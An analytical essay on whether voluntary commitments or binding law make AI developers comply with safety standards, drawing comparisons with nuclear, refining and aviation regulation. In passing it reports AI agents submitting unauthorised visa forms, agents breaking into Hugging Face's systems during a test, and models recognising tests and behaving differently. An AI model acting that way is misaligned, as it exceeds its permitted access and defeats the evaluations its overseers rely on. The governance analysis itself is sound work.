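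These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. If a company has to name its auditor, anyone can find out whether it has hired one, whereas it was never clear what would count as advancing privacy. The accord also provides for an outside check, which the White House commitments lacked, but each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards. California's rules on auditors' independence would apparently not cover such an audit, because they apply only to audits of controls that state law requires.

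The accord is self-regulation under government observation, and it is not yet clear how closely the government will watch. A federal task force created on October 4, the Super Intelligence Force, soon told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The directive was prompted by the discovery that Anthropic's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

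The head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, so its instruction presumably created no new legal duty. Clayton's deputy, Scott Kupor, said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, and wanted officials to be able to verify compliance and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also pointed to existing product liability laws. Those laws could give even voluntary AI standards some force in court, as negligence law does for an industry's tank code.

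The visa applications also show how little a binding rule may cover. According to National Law Review, California defines a critical safety incident as one involving stolen or exposed model weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The twenty unfinished visa forms hurt nobody, so unless the agents had deceived Anthropic, the company probably had no duty under that law to report them, even though other developers could learn from this kind of near miss.

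### Whether the new laws have changed anything

There is almost no evidence yet that AI companies changed their conduct because a rule became binding. SB 53 is the oldest of the American state laws in the table, and Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge its effect. No enforcement action under it appears to have become public since then. New York's law applies from January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

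A year without a known penalty in California could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking, as was largely true of OSHA's process safety rule before the Texas City explosion.

The companies' frameworks also do not show conclusively whether California's law, SB 53, has had an effect. Twelve companies had published a framework before the law required it, most of them because they had promised to in Seoul. The law may have affected how companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic explained its change of policy in February 2026, after SB 53 had begun to require large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind made their unexplained changes before that requirement took effect. This is consistent with the law having an effect, but it involves only three companies, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to explain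 its change. A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes to satisfy the law.

It would be fairly easy to score the same companies again on the same criteria, because Stelling and colleagues have published their reasons for all 780 of their scores. If SB 53 improves frameworks, those of the large developers it covers should have improved more than those of the smaller or foreign companies it does not cover. If companies are writing more cautiously to avoid fines, the covered companies' frameworks should have become vaguer. Neither result would show whether the companies do what they have written. Someone would have to examine their internal practices to find that out.

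## How far the evidence from other industries applies to AI

Evidence from nuclear power, oil refining and aviation applies to AI developers only to the extent that they are in a similar situation. Compliance in those industries depended on six conditions, and AI developers clearly meet only one of them.

| Condition | Where it held | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bear the cost of one another's accidents | US nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island | Partly: they share a reputation, but no insurer or fund |
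| Few and identifiable firms | US nuclear utilities | Yes, though newcomers need no licence |
| An agreed measure of safe performance | Radiation doses and unplanned shutdowns at reactors | No |
| Inspectors with access and expertise | INPO | Partly, where companies choose to admit them |
| A regulator ready to act | The NRC at Peach Bottom | In Europe; weakly in some US states |
| Standards mature enough to write into law | The boiler code | For parts of computer security, but otherwise mostly not |

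### What one developer's accident costs the others

A disaster at one AI company could turn customers and governments against the whole industry, as happened to American utilities after Three Mile Island. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects developers to free-ride on this shared reputation because the industry is so competitive. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Trout accepts that no AI accident on that scale had yet happened, so the argument relies on evidence from other industries.

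AI developers probably have less reason than the utilities to police one another. An AI company can pick up the customers a rival loses after an accident, which most utilities couldn't do because they served separate regions. A government may also rescue an industry that it considers vital to the economy or national security, and companies that expect a rescue have less to fear from a rival's disaster than companies that expect a crackdown. Trout thinks American administrations increasingly see AI as vital in this way.

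Making developers share the cost of one another's accidents might not be enough to change this. American reactor owners have had to do so under the Price-Anderson Act since 1975, but they created an effective industry body only after Three Mile Island. They also had liability insurance before the accident, from an insurer they did not own. Trout therefore recommends a law that makes the leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The mutual could then inspect its members. This is plausible, but the reactor owners founded their mutual just after Three Mile Island had frightened them, and that fear may explain its success as much as the form of ownership does.

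Trout describes another danger, the "unilateralist's curse", which would remain even if every developer put the public first. Suppose each developer tests its model honestly but has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 10 per cent with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33 per cent with twenty. A second opinion from outside the company would reduce this risk.

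The small number of leading developers makes such arrangements easier. Six companies signed the White House accord, including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, whereas INPO had to deal with 26 chief executives. Members of the developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to *FMF Information-Sharing*. But the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says the field is still in the early stages of building ways to share information and report incidents, and suggests learning from aviation and nuclear energy. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. An agreement to share information does not provide for inspections of companies' offices, and no insurer penalises a company that leaves.

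### What inspectors can see and measure

A nuclear inspector can compare plants by their unplanned shutdowns. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. Developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists some of their faults: a model may have seen the problems during training, and a score may not measure what people think it measures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to do this, but a model may learn to do it without anyone intending it.

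Outsiders had little access to AI companies until recently. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators could only use a model as a customer would, and companies set the terms of any deeper access in confidential contracts. Evaluators usually examined a model once, even though companies keep changing their systems. They rarely looked at how the company managed risk.

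Testing a model just before its release can also be too late. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer with an employee's access. But the point about timing is sound, since a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

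Two companies have since given outside evaluators more access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

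These evaluators depend on the companies they examine, which decide what they may see and sometimes pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties, and the audit experiment in Gujarat supports their concern.

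An industry with few firms can regulate itself more easily, but it is harder to audit independently. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees loses a sixth of its income if one leaves. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### The regulator and the rulebook

INPO needed the NRC when Peach Bottom's owner ignored it. Trout cites researchers who argue that nuclear self-regulation keeps working partly because utilities constantly face the threat of stricter regulation. American AI developers have no comparable federal regulator to back up their promises. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will "stick to a self-regulatory framework" after the accord. The European Commission can impose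 large fines and some states can impose smaller ones, so the threat to developers is real but uneven.

AI has no standard as settled as the boiler code that a government could cite in a law. Computer security comes closest. However, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a variety of standards and differ in when they require stronger protection. A government could therefore make some security controls binding now, but it would have to choose among competing documents or write its own.

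### Where the published comparisons disagree

Simpson, Ortega and Trager are among the more hopeful about voluntary bodies. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that industry consortia can use companies' expertise to make AI safer without overburdening them. They make five recommendations to consortia and two to national regulators. But they chose two industries in which consortia had been key to better safety, and both had strong regulators. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had no comparable success in reducing pollution, would be a less encouraging model.

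Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including some that worked badly. The regimes covered nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records and payment cards, among others. They conclude that a regime needs an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied.

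The examples include failures under both law and voluntary standards. The rules protecting American health records are binding, but the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The payment card industry runs its own standard, and some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known weaknesses, so firms with serious security holes received certificates. These failures support the view that checking matters, although health breaches may also have risen because hospitals moved their records onto computers.

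Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards high for both security and compliance, but expect them to burden AI companies most. They rate industry-led certification medium-low on both, and purely voluntary cooperation low. These ratings are judgements, and the researchers say they could not firmly conclude which kind of regime produces the best security, because firms publish so little about their security performance. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

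*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, goes further and finds that voluntary governance alone cannot verify what companies do, because verification needs a trusted third party. This conflicts less with Simpson and colleagues than it seems to, because *Beyond Training* defines self-regulation to exclude consortia that set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories. An AI developers' version of INPO might therefore fall outside that definition, even though it is the kind of voluntary body Simpson and colleagues have in mind.

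Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the companies, while a separate body with government backing accredits the auditors and can remove them. They doubt that governments can keep enough experts to do all the auditing themselves, and they do not want one institution to control it. But they warn against letting companies certify too much of their own work, as Boeing did before the two 737 MAX crashes.

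Most research on applying other industries' safety standards to AI is optimistic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, describes work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks. Part of the optimism may come from the choice of examples, because researchers looking for a model naturally turn to industries that became safe. The institutions in those industries can look more effective than they would be elsewhere.

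Negligence law can also give voluntary standards some legal force without a new statute. If an AI company publishes a promise to test its models for a certain danger, skips the test and injures someone, a court could treat that promise, or rivals' promises, much as it would treat an industry's tank code. But this applies only after someone has been hurt and can show that the skipped test caused the injury. It would also be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, which could cost far more than the $20 billion or so that Trout gives as the upper limit of commercial insurance.

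### Objections to the comparison

**Nobody can yet verify that a highly capable model is safe.** An inspector can confirm that a relief valve opens at the right pressure, but a model that passes every test may still behave dangerously in a situation the testers did not think of. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit and say that the upper two are not yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

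Defenders of the comparison can reply that inspectors can check narrower things. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims, such as a claim that the company's monitoring software covers every internal use of a model. Regulators of older industries also enforce management systems whose effect on catastrophes they cannot measure. This answers the objection for implementation but not for outcomes, because a developer could keep every promise and still build a dangerous model. The older evidence is therefore a better guide to whether AI companies would follow a rule than to whether following it would make their models safe.

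**AI changes faster than safety standards do.** The American offshore regulator was still citing a 2004 standard in 2026, and Mitch and colleagues report that the government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, withdraw it when those conditions change, and return after a major release or a serious incident. The law could then require the audit without fixing its technical content. Schuett and colleagues have the same aim in proposing to begin with binding principles and add detail later. Their proposal assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety measures but lack the right incentives, and that a regulator can judge a company's methods better than it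 can write detailed rules. If the regulator lacks the expertise to judge those methods, principles will leave companies largely free to do as they like. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions prove wrong. Rapid change is a good reason to keep technical details out of law, but it also makes voluntary standards obsolete.

**Rivals abroad may not be bound by the same rules.** Mitch and colleagues mention the concern that strict security rules could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. The ten-firm example shows why companies might object even if the public gained. Suppose a law makes only six of the ten firms take the $5 million precaution. The public saves $36 million, but each of the six firms ends up about $0.3 million worse off than if nobody had acted, because it saves $3 million through its own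 precaution and about $1.7 million through the other five's. The four exempt firms each gain $2 million without paying for the precaution.

That benefit to the public would shrink if customers moved to the exempt firms. A government can limit this by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as the European Union already does with American AI companies and foreign airlines. It has less power over developers that don't sell there or that publish their model weights for anyone to download. The objection is therefore strongest against costly rules that one country adopts alone, and weakest against rules that require developers to protect their model weights, since these make it harder for foreign rivals to steal the technology.

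### A test case: protecting model weights

The security of model weights is also a good case for comparing the three views of compliance, because outsiders can test it by trying to steal the weights. An earlier RAND study set out five levels of security for weights. In 2024, AI companies could document less of what they had promised the White House on weight security than in any other area.

A developer already has a commercial reason to protect its weights, but that reason may not justify protecting them against every thief. Suppose, using invented figures, that protection against ordinary criminals costs $20 million a year and saves the developer $50 million in expected losses. Protection against a hostile state's hackers costs another $200 million and saves the developer another $60 million and the public $400 million. The developer will pay for the basic protection without a law, but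 it will pay for the rest only if expected penalties or other pressure are worth more than $140 million a year to it. A gap that large would be hard to close with fines as small as California's.

Suppose a standard asks developers to protect their weights against a hostile state. Taken in their simplest forms, the three views predict different results:

| View | Standard stays voluntary | Binding, without inspection | Binding, with audits |
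|---|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation drives compliance | Developers stop at protection that pays for itself | Most developers add the costly protection | Little further change |
| Industry can police itself | Developers reach the standard if their own body tests them and presses laggards | Little change, and perhaps less candour about break-ins | More paperwork, with little gain in security |
| Inspection and penalties drive compliance | Good written policies, but gaps in costly protection | Better policies, with nearly the same gaps | Gaps close where auditors look and failures are expensive |

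Developers could have impressive written policies whichever of these three views is right, so a better measure would be how often hired specialists succeed in reaching the weights. Suppose a team makes ten attempts on each of ten developers and succeeds in 60 of the 100 while the standard is voluntary. A fall to 20 after the standard became law but before any audits would favour the legal view. If successes stayed near 60 until audits began and then fell, that would favour the inspection view. Defenders of self-regulation would expect few successes from the start among developers whose industry body tested its members, and little change later.

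The experiment would have to avoid becoming an inspection itself. The specialists could withhold their results from the regulator, so that a company faced no penalty if they succeeded, but they could hardly avoid telling the company that it was vulnerable to theft. The company's repairs would then make the law look more effective than it was. Attackers' tools would also improve between rounds, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

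Choosing at random which developers the auditors visit first would solve much of this problem, since the developers visited earlier and later would face the same law, specialists and new tools. It would not help measure the effect of the law itself, which would reach every developer at once. With only ten developers, chance could still mislead researchers, because ten attempts on one company mostly test the same defences. A hundred attempts would therefore provide little more information than ten separate observations. That would be enough to detect a fall from 60 successful attempts to 20 if it occurred at nearly every company, but probably not a fall from 60 to 50.
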